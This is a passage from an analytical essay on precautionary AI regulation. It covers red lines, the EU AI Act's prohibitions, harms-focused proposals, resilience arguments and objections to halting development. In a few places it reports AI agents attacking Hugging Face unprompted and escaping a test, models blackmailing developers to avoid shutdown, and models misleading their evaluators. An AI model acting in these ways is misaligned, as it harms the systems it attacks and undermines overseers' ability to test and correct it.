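- No system should "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously if they cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- No system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

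The statement has no separate list of exceptions, but each line contains a word that someone will have to interpret. Its rule on self-improvement is stricter than the Global Call's example because it requires a human to assist as well as approve. An executive who authorises a year of unattended self-improvement would break it. The rule doesn't specify how much assistance is enough, so a programmer who only presses a button each morning would arguably satisfy it.

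The other four red lines depend on the one on deception, because nobody can enforce them by testing a model that can fool its testers. The word "consistently" makes the deception line too narrow for this purpose, since a model that misleads its evaluators only once, about its ability to build a weapon, could do as much damage as one that always lies.

IDAIS also puts the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. It also says that governments should register large training runs, and that countries whose rules fail an international audit should lose access to global markets. The statement combines prohibitions with strong precaution more openly than the Global Call does. But "convincingly" doesn't specify how much doubt may remain, and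 a set of tests is much weaker evidence than a mathematical proof.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face unprompted and did little economic damage. The attack shows how such wording works in practice. The line on cyberattacks covers what a system can do, so a regulator could argue that agents capable of this attack were capable of a costlier one. OpenAI could answer that nobody had demonstrated it. Under the Global Call's example, the two would dispute whether an escape from a test counts as an "uncontrolled release".

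### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned some red lines into law. Article 5 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits selling or using AI for eight practices in the EU. These prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The maximum fine for violating them is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

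| Prohibited practice | What the article still allows |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Techniques unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | The same |
| Social scoring | Scores that lead to proportionate treatment in a related context |
| Predicting crimes from profiling or personality alone | Supporting a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
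| Collecting facial images indiscriminately for recognition databases | Targeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | Medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data |
| Identifying people live in public places for the police | Searches for certain victims, suspects and threats |

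The last prohibition has the longest list of exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law has to allow it, and a judge or independent authority has to approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. They must also consider the harm that would result from not using the system and how using it would affect people's rights.

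That is an explicit weighing of benefits against harms, which a red line is supposed to rule out. For the police, this part of Article 5 works like a licence with a demanding test, though it still prohibits use for any purpose that isn't on the list.

The exceptions exist because a binding law needs votes from governments whose police forces want the technology. All of UNESCO's member states adopted its Recommendation, which rejects AI for social scoring and mass surveillance without a comparable list of exceptions, but the Recommendation is not binding. Negotiators of a future treaty on red lines would probably face the same choice between allowing exceptions and giving up binding force.

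Article 5 of the AI Act deals mostly with uses of AI. Its rule on manipulation also covers how a system behaves, because it applies to techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's decisions. A company could break it with a chatbot that learned to manipulate users without anyone intending this. The harm only has to be reasonably likely, so regulators can act before anyone is harmed. But nothing in the article forbids a model that can copy itself or escape human control. The Act also excludes military systems, so Article 5 doesn't cover autonomous weapons.

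### Türk's call and the statement on self-improvement

In his opening speech to the Human Rights Council on September 7, 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). He wanted the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to come together "around agreed red lines", a phrase that Citizen Digital also quotes. He asked for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry as well.

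Türk did not list the red lines, but he came close to describing one. He said AI that "escapes its testing environment", or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful". Both had already happened in some form. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and to published evaluations in which models had behaved like blackmailers. Türk's description would be easier to apply as a red line than "power-seeking", since people can usually tell afterwards whether a system has escaped. However, people could use it to identify a dangerous system only after that system had done something dangerous.

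He also supported an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. In the same speech, he mentioned reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before. If the reports are right, the ban is now at least partly a matter of prevention.

A week later Türk published an open letter with more modest requests. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he asked host countries to make companies report serious incidents, to verify what AI systems can do, and to require human rights due diligence, which means checking for harm to people's rights and acting on the findings. These are middle forms of precaution, because a company could comply with all of them and keep developing AI. But Türk also wrote that no company should decide by itself "which risks the world must accept".

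On September 24, the organisers of the Global Call joined AI Safety Connect in a new appeal, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to "limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". It says Türk has already asked companies for such a limit. The signatories complain that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want governments to build on those limits to create a common threshold that independent experts verify.

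The word "until" gives the September statement's demand an exit condition, so it isn't a red line in the FAQ's sense. It is closer to strong precaution, because an independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, even for internal use. The demand still covers more than the Global Call's example on self-improvement. A company could satisfy that example by authorising the work, but under the September statement, authorisation would not be enough once a system passed the threshold.

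The signatories leave the threshold to negotiation, and it will be hard to set, as Anthropic found with its own. "Limit" could mean anything from a complete stop to a slower pace. The phrase "can be done safely" has the same weakness as in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, since one safe method might lift the restriction for everyone.

### The deadline

The Global Call set a deadline of the end of 2026 for governments to reach an agreement with working enforcement. The FAQ accepts a weaker outcome, either a UN resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers that launches treaty talks. Either could happen without any red line being in force.

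The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would produce a list in July. By the summer they reported workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. The same six topics came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This shows agreement on subjects but not on wording. Mass surveillance, one of the few examples in the FAQ without a real qualifier, isn't among the six.

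The UN held its Global Dialogue on July 6 and 7, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The Stack reported that the next conference, which is supposed to move towards international regulation, will take place in May 2027. In late September AI Safety Connect was still asking governments to "open negotiations", and the leaders who called for control of frontier models that week proposed only to explore a new institution. An enforceable agreement by December 31 therefore looks unachievable, though a statement launching talks would take much less time.

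### The test case

In the test case, reviewers put the chance of losing control of a planned model at 0.1 to 10 percent. Article 5 wouldn't prevent the training run, because training a powerful model isn't a prohibited practice. The Global Call's examples of red lines on AI uses wouldn't prevent it either.

The example on termination is relevant because it forbids developing a system that people can't switch off after losing control of it. But the rule doesn't take account of how likely a model is to cross the line. The model either crosses it or doesn't, and nobody knows which before training. If a regulator has to show that the model would cross the line, the run goes ahead, because even the most pessimistic reviewer thinks that crossing it is unlikely. If the developer has to "convincingly demonstrate" that the model won't, as in the Beijing statement, the run has to wait, because tests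 of an earlier model were inconclusive.

The September statement on self-improvement would add a restriction if the developer planned to use the model to build its successors and the model passed an agreed threshold. Governments have not yet agreed on a threshold.

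## Precaution argued from harms already happening

Most red lines on AI behaviour are meant to prevent future dangers, but other critics argue from harms that AI systems already cause. Police have arrested innocent people after facial recognition software misidentified them, employers reject applicants with software that nobody has checked for bias, and gas turbines that power some data centres pollute nearby neighbourhoods. These critics often distrust talk of human extinction, and some think it helps the companies that build AI. Yet several of their proposals place as heavy a burden of proof on developers as the calls to ban superintelligence do.

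### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter of March 2023 cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands.

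They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for their products' output. They placed responsibility for safety on the companies but did not ask for a pause or for approval before release. A developer could have met their demands and immediately trained a larger model. This is a middle form of precaution, and it requires stronger evidence than the pause letter did because it responds to harms that people can already point to.

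In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, and called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The charge of hype has held up less well than the rest of the reply. In 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that AI would soon compete with skilled people, but by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a professional a day or more. The complaint about concentrated power applies even if AI is weak, and if anything it gets stronger as the systems improve.

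### Weighing costs before building

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) advised researchers to weigh "the environmental and financial costs first" and to check, before developing a model, whether it fits their goals and the values of the people it affects. One way to do this is a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why.

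"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Unlike an accident, this harm occurs every time a model is trained, even if the model turns out to be useless. A developer can estimate it in advance, so nobody needs a precautionary principle to take it into account.

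The harms from training data are harder to predict. A model trained on unfiltered web pages may pick up insults and stereotypes that nobody notices until it repeats them. Bender and colleagues recommended curating and documenting datasets instead of "ingesting everything on the web", and collecting no more data than a team can afford to document. A binding rule to this effect would have seriously limited AI development, since no company has documented the trillions of words behind its largest models in that much detail. But the recommendation was only advice to researchers, and most of the industry ignored it.

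### Zero trust

In August 2023, two campaign groups, Accountable Tech and EPIC, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, turned similar concerns into proposals for legislators. Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) takes its name from computer security, where a "zero trust" network checks every request, whoever sends it. The groups wanted governments to enforce existing laws immediately, adopt simple prohibitions, and make companies prove "their systems are not harmful" at each phase of a system's life.

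Enforcing existing law is prevention. If a tool discriminates against tenants, a housing regulator can act on the evidence without any new theory of risk.

The prohibitions would cover emotion recognition, predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces, social scoring, and fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers. The list resembles Article 5 of the EU's AI Act but has no exceptions, such as one for police looking for a missing child. The groups would also bar the dominant cloud companies from owning large commercial AI businesses, much as American law once separated railways from firms that depended on them. That rule addresses market power, so it would apply even if every model were safe.

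The framework becomes strong precaution when it puts the burden of proof on companies. Before deployment, a company would have to show that it had dealt with the potential for serious harm and that its system worked as advertised, and regulators could demand more tests before approving it. How hard this would be depends on which of the framework's standards a regulator applies. No company can prove that a system is "not harmful" in every situation. But the groups also use drug approval as a model, and drug companies only have to show that benefits outweigh risks. Elsewhere the groups want companies to document "reasonably foreseeable harms" and propose ways to reduce them where possible, which a careful company could do in weeks. The drug standard is probably closest to what the groups meant, since they describe it at length.

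Accountable Tech and its partners accused industry leaders of playing up the threat of extinction to delay regulation, and also used the same warnings to argue that the stakes are too high for "blind trust". These positions are compatible, because a regulator can hold a company to its own description of its product, whether or not the company believes it. But the case for the heaviest burden in the framework then rests partly on a danger that the groups preferred not to emphasise.

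### Approval as for medicines

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines the comparison with drugs more closely, but takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It finds that approval before sale suits finished products, such as software that looks for early signs of disease, because testers know what the product is for, but suits general-purpose models poorly, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. For general-purpose models, the institute recommends at least compulsory documentation and suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. These are the models that worry people who fear extinction, and the proposals for them are weaker than the 2023 framework.

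The AI Now Institute argues for prior approval because acting after a product is on sale works badly. Its *What Does the FDA Do?* describes how investigations of AI products often begin with a whistleblower or a critical news story. People without access to a journalist are less likely to get redress, and redress often comes too late to repair the damage. Regulators have the most influence before a sale, when the company needs something from them.

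Its most distinctive proposal is to test both whether a system is safe and whether it works. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1 in 100 good applicants. An employer might defend that if the tool chose much better staff than a manager would. If it chose no better than chance, there would be no benefit to justify even this small harm.

The AI Now Institute also points out that the buyer of an AI system is often not the person at risk. A patient can refuse a drug, but a job applicant usually can't refuse the employer's software and may not know about it. This is a good reason to be stricter with such tools than with products whose users accept the risk themselves.

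Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) make a broader argument in the institute's report *Artificial Power*. They reject the industry's current path of ever larger AI because it gives a few companies more power "whether or not the technology even works well", so no proof of safety would answer their objection. They also argued that AI often fails at basic tasks and had no profitable use in sight, claims that have dated quickly. The rule that companies must show that their systems work doesn't depend on those claims, since a company with a good product can meet it.

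AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* sets out the detailed agenda. It adds prohibitions on using surveillance data to set prices or wages, using AI to deny health insurance claims, and replacing public school teachers with AI. It would also keep foundation models (large models that companies adapt for many purposes) out of power grids, military use and nuclear facilities until they pass the traditional tests of safety engineering. This last restriction is one of the clearest examples of strong precaution in the debate, because it has a defined scope, uses an established kind of test, and ends when the models pass.

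### Faces, chatbots and data centres

Facial recognition was the first AI technology to attract bans. In 2018 Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. In 2020 Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition software to police for 12 months, and it later extended the halt indefinitely. Members of Congress also proposed a moratorium in 2020 on federal use of the technology until Congress expressly authorised such use.

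Two different objections support these measures. The software makes mistakes, which better software could fix, and it lets the state follow everyone, a problem that gets worse as the software improves. Fixing the mistakes should therefore end a ban only if they were the sole reason for it.

Critics object that emotion recognition may not measure anything reliable. A 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues found that people scowl only about 30 percent of the time when they are angry. An employer who uses such software to spot angry staff will miss most of them and wrongly flag people who scowl in concentration.

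Lawmakers have more recently turned to companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. After several parents sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides, California's legislature passed two bills in 2025. SB 243, now in force, makes operators maintain a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide and remind minors every three hours to take a break. AB 1064 would have forbidden companies to offer a child a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it could amount to a total ban on minors' use of the chatbots.

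He was probably right about the effect, since few chatbots could meet such a standard. Supporters could answer that a product that might encourage a child to self-harm should stay off the market until it meets that standard. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an outright ban on AI companions for minors that October. In January 2026, California state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year moratorium on toys with built-in chatbots, to give regulators time to write rules.

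Data centres have a longer history of pauses. Local activism led to halts in the Netherlands and Chile, according to AI Now Institute. In 2024 Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana group, called for a moratorium on the largest new data centres because of their demands on resources and the cost to local people. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. A long halt would also slow the training of frontier models, whether or not its supporters worry about extinction.

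| Proposal | Harm | Evidence required | Remedy | Who must prove what | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Parrots paper, 2021 | Emissions, cost, biased text | Estimates and known cases | Weighing costs before building | Researchers, to themselves | Not stated |
| Reply to the pause letter, 2023 | Exploitation, synthetic media, concentrated power | Harms already visible | Disclosure and accountability | Companies answer for their products | Not stated |
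| Zero Trust, 2023 | Any harm, including bias and lost privacy | None for an individual system | Five bans; approval before deployment | Companies, that systems are not harmful | Approval; none for the bans |
| Drug-style review, 2024 | Harms greater than benefits | None for an individual product | Review before sale | Maker, that the product is safe and works | Approval, then monitoring |
| AI Now's rule for safety-critical uses, 2025 | Failure of grids, weapons or nuclear sites | None for an individual model | Ban on foundation models there | Whoever wants to use the model, by engineering tests | Passing the tests |
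| San Francisco's ban, 2019 | Threats to civil liberties | Past use and known errors | Ban on use by the city | Nobody | Repeal |
| SB 243, 2025 | Harm to users, especially minors | None for an individual chatbot | Safeguards and reminders | The state or a user, that the operator broke the rules | Repeal |
| AB 1064, vetoed in 2025 | Self-harm and other harm to children | A foreseeable capability | No access for children | In practice the company, that the chatbot lacks it | A chatbot that qualifies |
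| Padilla's toy bill, 2026 | Harm to children | Early incidents | Moratorium on sales | Nobody | Four years |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, 2026 | Costs to workers, consumers and the environment | Harms from existing centres | Moratorium on construction | Nobody | New federal safeguards |

### Precaution or prevention?

Critics of present harms can name victims, whereas people who fear extinction have to argue from forecasts. The critics' case therefore sounds like prevention, and part of it is, because some of these harms have known causes, such as a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match or fumes from a gas turbine.

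Other harms are real, but people disagree about their size or cause. The chatbot lawsuits concern children who died after long conversations with chatbots. In the United States, roughly 1 in 10,000 people in their late teens die by suicide each year. If a million of them used a companion chatbot, about 100 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of their conversations would look terrible afterwards, because people in despair talk about it. The chatbot might have caused further deaths or prevented some, and individual cases can't show which. Restricting chatbots for children is therefore partly precaution, although the transcripts provide regulators with much more evidence than a survey of worried experts would.

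The dispute over data centres is mostly about future growth. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that their electricity use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. But the agency also expects that some planned projects will never be built. A national halt because of what all the planned centres together might do to electricity bills is closer to precaution than a town's refusal of one polluting plant, which is prevention.

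The burden of proof in the Zero Trust framework is at least as heavy as in the Statement on Superintelligence, and it applies to far more systems. Even the seller of a résumé filter would have to meet it, whereas the Statement does not cover ordinary software. The framework's harm threshold is also much lower, since discrimination against a few hundred applicants would be enough to cross it.

Yet the seller of the résumé filter has a realistic chance of meeting the burden of proof. If the filter approves applicants from two groups at the same rate of about 20 percent, a trial with about 3,100 applicants from each group could give a regulator 95 percent confidence that the approval rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. Nobody can run a comparable trial to test whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. Requiring proof therefore serves as a quality check on the résumé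 filter but bans superintelligence for an unknown length of time.

The lower threshold has drawbacks. Mistakenly banning one résumé filter does little damage, but a rule that covers thousands of products will lead to many such mistakes, and small companies will find the tests hardest to afford.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, share much of this concern about present harms but think the right policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy, like electricity, and that inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter more than a takeover by machines.

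Critics of precaution make three main objections. The first is that the risks of an AI system are hard to know before people use it. The second is that estimates of catastrophic risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. The third is that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

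They also think that limiting who can build powerful AI makes society more fragile. If most applications run on a few companies' models, one flaw can affect all of them, much as worms once spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. Licences also strengthen the companies that already have them, which adds to the concentration of power that the AI Now Institute wants to break up.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan set out when precaution might still be acceptable. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it responds to anticipated harms, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this test, a rule against discriminatory hiring software needs little justification,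 because the harm is documented and the rule falls on those who cause it, while a ban on superintelligence needs a great deal. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, likewise notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws about "here-and-now harms".

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with some critics of present harms, however. They object to laws that treat all of insurance or hiring as "high-risk", because an insurer may use AI only to read scanned forms. This is a fair criticism of broad categories, but it has less force against the AI Now Institute's proposed ban on using AI to deny claims, which would still let insurers use AI to read forms.

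Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience is strongest where defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and the two point out that these programs have mostly helped defenders. They would rather guard against engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA than by restricting models. They add that restrictions gain only a few months before openly available models catch up.

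A few months can be valuable, though, if defenders need them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind in hacking. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that 217 of the flaws on Anthropic's public list of AI-discovered flaws had fixes, and another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers. Finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them, so more time before attackers get the same tools would help. Relying on resilience also means assuming that society survives the first shock and can learn from it. That assumption is reasonable for fraud or a power cut, but it is the point in dispute in debates about extinction.

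### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as the philosopher Huw Price recounts in *Big bang, low bar*. The worry was that fear of extinction would draw limited attention away from bias or fraud. This effect can be tested, at least on the public's attention.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT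 had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style constant. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third rated all three.

The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

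One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that there was no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms.

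The experiments have limits as a test of the critics' claim. Reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

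The critics' best evidence concerns institutions. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how existential risk dominated the agenda of Britain's AI summit in 2023, while Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech about other harms on the sidelines. But this doesn't show that governments would otherwise have passed laws against bias. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each step of the argument and finds the causal links doubtful. For instance, some critics blame talk of extinction for the surge of investment in AI, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear.

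California's record also counts against a simple trade-off between addressing present harms and addressing catastrophic risks. In the autumn of 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks, and the law on companion chatbots two weeks apart. One state's example doesn't settle the matter, but legislators there were evidently able to act on both.

### Where the camps meet

People from both camps now support some of the same measures. The examples of red lines that accompany the Global Call include both social scoring and self-replicating AI. The Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen both belonged to the coalition that asked the Senate for binding safety standards in September 2026. A year earlier, two Public Citizen leaders had given feedback on Brennan and colleagues' report. Even Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers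 as common ground.

There is a theoretical case for cooperation too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a public that no longer believes any video or official statement would cope badly with an engineered pandemic. On this view, someone who cares only about extinction still has reason to fight disinformation.

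The two camps agree about the burden of proof more than either usually admits. In 2024 Kak and Myers West, the AI Now Institute's directors, called for rules that make companies "demonstrate products are safe before they release them". The Future of Life Institute had asked for much the same thing in 2023, and both institutes have used drug approval as a model.

They disagree about what should happen once a company has met the burden. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow development to resume with scientific consensus and public consent. The AI Now Institute argues that a safe superintelligence owned by one of today's technology companies would still be a disaster for democracy. Its *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* also warns against a compromise federal law that would require a little transparency and stop states from doing more. Someone worried mainly about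 frontier models might accept that deal if the federal rules for those models were good enough.

### The test case

In the test case, reviewers put the chance of losing control of a planned model at 0.1 to 10 percent. The reply to the pause letter would require the developer to publish its training data and the model's design but would allow training to begin. The Zero Trust framework places the burden on companies at every phase, so a regulator could use it to stop training, although nearly all its detailed requirements concern deployment. The AI Now Institute's 2025 agenda would keep the finished model out of power grids and nuclear facilities until it passed engineering tests.

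Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust the reviewers' percentages, let training go ahead, and focus on protecting hospitals and power grids from whatever the model made possible. A moratorium on building data centres would stop the training run only if the developer still needed to build one.

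## Whether strong precaution defeats itself: costs of delay and the paralysis objection

Stopping a training run prevents both the harm and the good the model would have done. Some critics think this defeats strong precaution, because the rule, applied consistently, also forbids precautionary measures such as stopping the run.

### The objection, premise by premise

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in 2003 against environmental regulation. Sunstein takes the strong principle to require regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. To be fair to its supporters, he adds that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility. His argument then has four steps:

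1. The rule forbids any step that may cause serious harm until someone has shown that the step is safe.
2. Restricting an activity is also a step, and it may cause serious harm.
3. Usually nobody can show beforehand that the restriction is safe.
4. The rule therefore forbids the restriction as well as the activity, and gives no guidance.

Most of Sunstein's evidence supports the second premise. Long drug trials protect patients from bad medicines, but other patients die waiting for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. The expense of a rule can also cause deaths, because poorer people tend to have worse health. One estimate is one death for every $7.25 million spent, so a $200 million rule could cause nearly 30 deaths. Sunstein doesn't endorse that figure. He only needs it to be plausible, since a strong rule requires regulators to take plausible dangers seriously.

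He attributes the principle's popularity to how people perceive risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. The principle seems to give clear guidance because its users consider only some of the risks.

The argument works if "step" includes what governments do. Most of the AI texts avoid the contradiction by naming the activity that has to wait. The Statement on Superintelligence, for example, forbids building superintelligence but not banning it, so its instruction is clear. Its supporters still have to explain why a developer must show that training is safe when a government doesn't have to show that a halt is safe. This charge of bias is harder to answer than the charge of incoherence.

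Philosophers also dispute a more formal version of the objection. Martin Peterson claimed in 2006 that the precautionary principle is an incoherent decision rule. Boyer-Kassem objected to that claim and later defended his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

### What a halt might cost

Critics mention lost benefits more than any other harm from delay. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. A one-year delay could lead to that many deaths only if the delayed technology would have prevented all of them. Halting a single training run would lead to far fewer. People could keep using existing models, new treatments need clinical trials, and Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would reduce death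 rates quickly.

Other technologies provide some evidence that delay can kill. In ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin cite research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of people from malnutrition in African countries that were slow to approve them.

The economic loss could be large too. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) supposes that AI might raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. If so, a one-year delay would keep incomes about 7 percent below their no-delay level for as long as the fast growth lasted. Jones chose the 10 percent figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt, not as a forecast.

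A halt could also give less careful developers an advantage. This concern is well supported if one company stops alone, because its closest rivals are probably only months behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI pauses, finds that a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before a follower overtakes it. However, the model starts the follower six months behind and includes a 12-month window for the leader as a fixed assumption, so the result is weak evidence about real companies. A halt that binds every developer removes the problem only if they all comply.

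The third drawback of delay is a sudden jump in capability when the halt ends. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years, but researchers keep improving algorithms. If efficiency grows three to six times a year, as in the estimates cited earlier for compute limits, the same computers could do 9 to 36 times as much after two years, even without better chips. Developers might use all of that gain at once, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between.

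Nobody has observed such a jump, and Bostrom lists it as a possibility but gives no data. The figures are probably too high, because researchers learn partly from the large training runs that the halt would prevent. Governments could also raise the limits in stages. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on algorithms as well to avoid the problem, but this would make the halt more intrusive.

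The fourth cost is concentrated power. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might take a "strong control apparatus" and push the world towards totalitarianism. There is little evidence on this. Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors have not come to dominate the countries they visit, but unlike the body that eventually built superintelligence under MIRI's treaty, they don't hold a technology that every government wants. A six-month pause by a few companies would need much less enforcement than that treaty.

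Bostrom adds that people who call for a pause may lose credibility if they are ignored and no catastrophe follows. Events since 2023 don't support this. Companies ignored the pause letter, but three years later more than 1,100 of their employees, as well as leaders and ministers from 20 countries, were asking for ways to control or slow AI.

### Replies to the objection

One reply to the paralysis objection is to limit strong precaution to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Lower incomes and delayed medicines are bad, but they fall below that threshold, so the rule forbids the dangerous activity without also forbidding the act of restricting it. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes the strong version as one that isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage, so a rule with this limit is not quite the target of the objection.

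But the limit has to be high enough. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, counted $500 million in damage as a critical harm. A long halt to frontier training would probably cost more than that, so a rule that treated all losses of that size alike would forbid the halt. Even a high limit doesn't help if the restriction could itself be catastrophic. Eliezer Yudkowsky would enforce his moratorium with airstrikes even at some risk of nuclear war. A rule triggered by the mere possibility of catastrophe would forbid both his moratorium and the AI it is meant to stop.

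The philosopher Daniel Steel responds to the paralysis objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He treats a version of the principle as a combination of a harm, a level of knowledge and a recommended precaution. The version must be consistent, meaning that it does not also recommend against its own precaution, and efficient, meaning that it prefers cheaper precautions to more expensive ones.

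A government that wants to restrict AI because it could, in a scientifically plausible way, cause a catastrophe would have to ask whether the restriction could plausibly cause one too. Airstrikes fail this test, while Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days almost certainly passes. A long halt by one careful company might fail because it could hand the lead to a reckless rival. Anthropic's current policy reflects this worry by making its promises to delay depend on its rivals.

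Steel's tests remove contradictions, but they can leave a government with no acceptable option. If every effective restriction carries some plausible risk of catastrophe, and so does unrestricted development, the government has to raise its standard of evidence until only one of the dangers meets it. But people disagree about which danger has the better evidence.

The last reply is that people can end an unnecessary halt and develop the technology a few years late, but if going ahead causes extinction, nobody can correct the mistake. This is a good reason to treat the two mistakes differently, but it overlooks people who die during the halt and never get the benefit. For them the delay is as final as extinction, and Bostrom bases his case on them.

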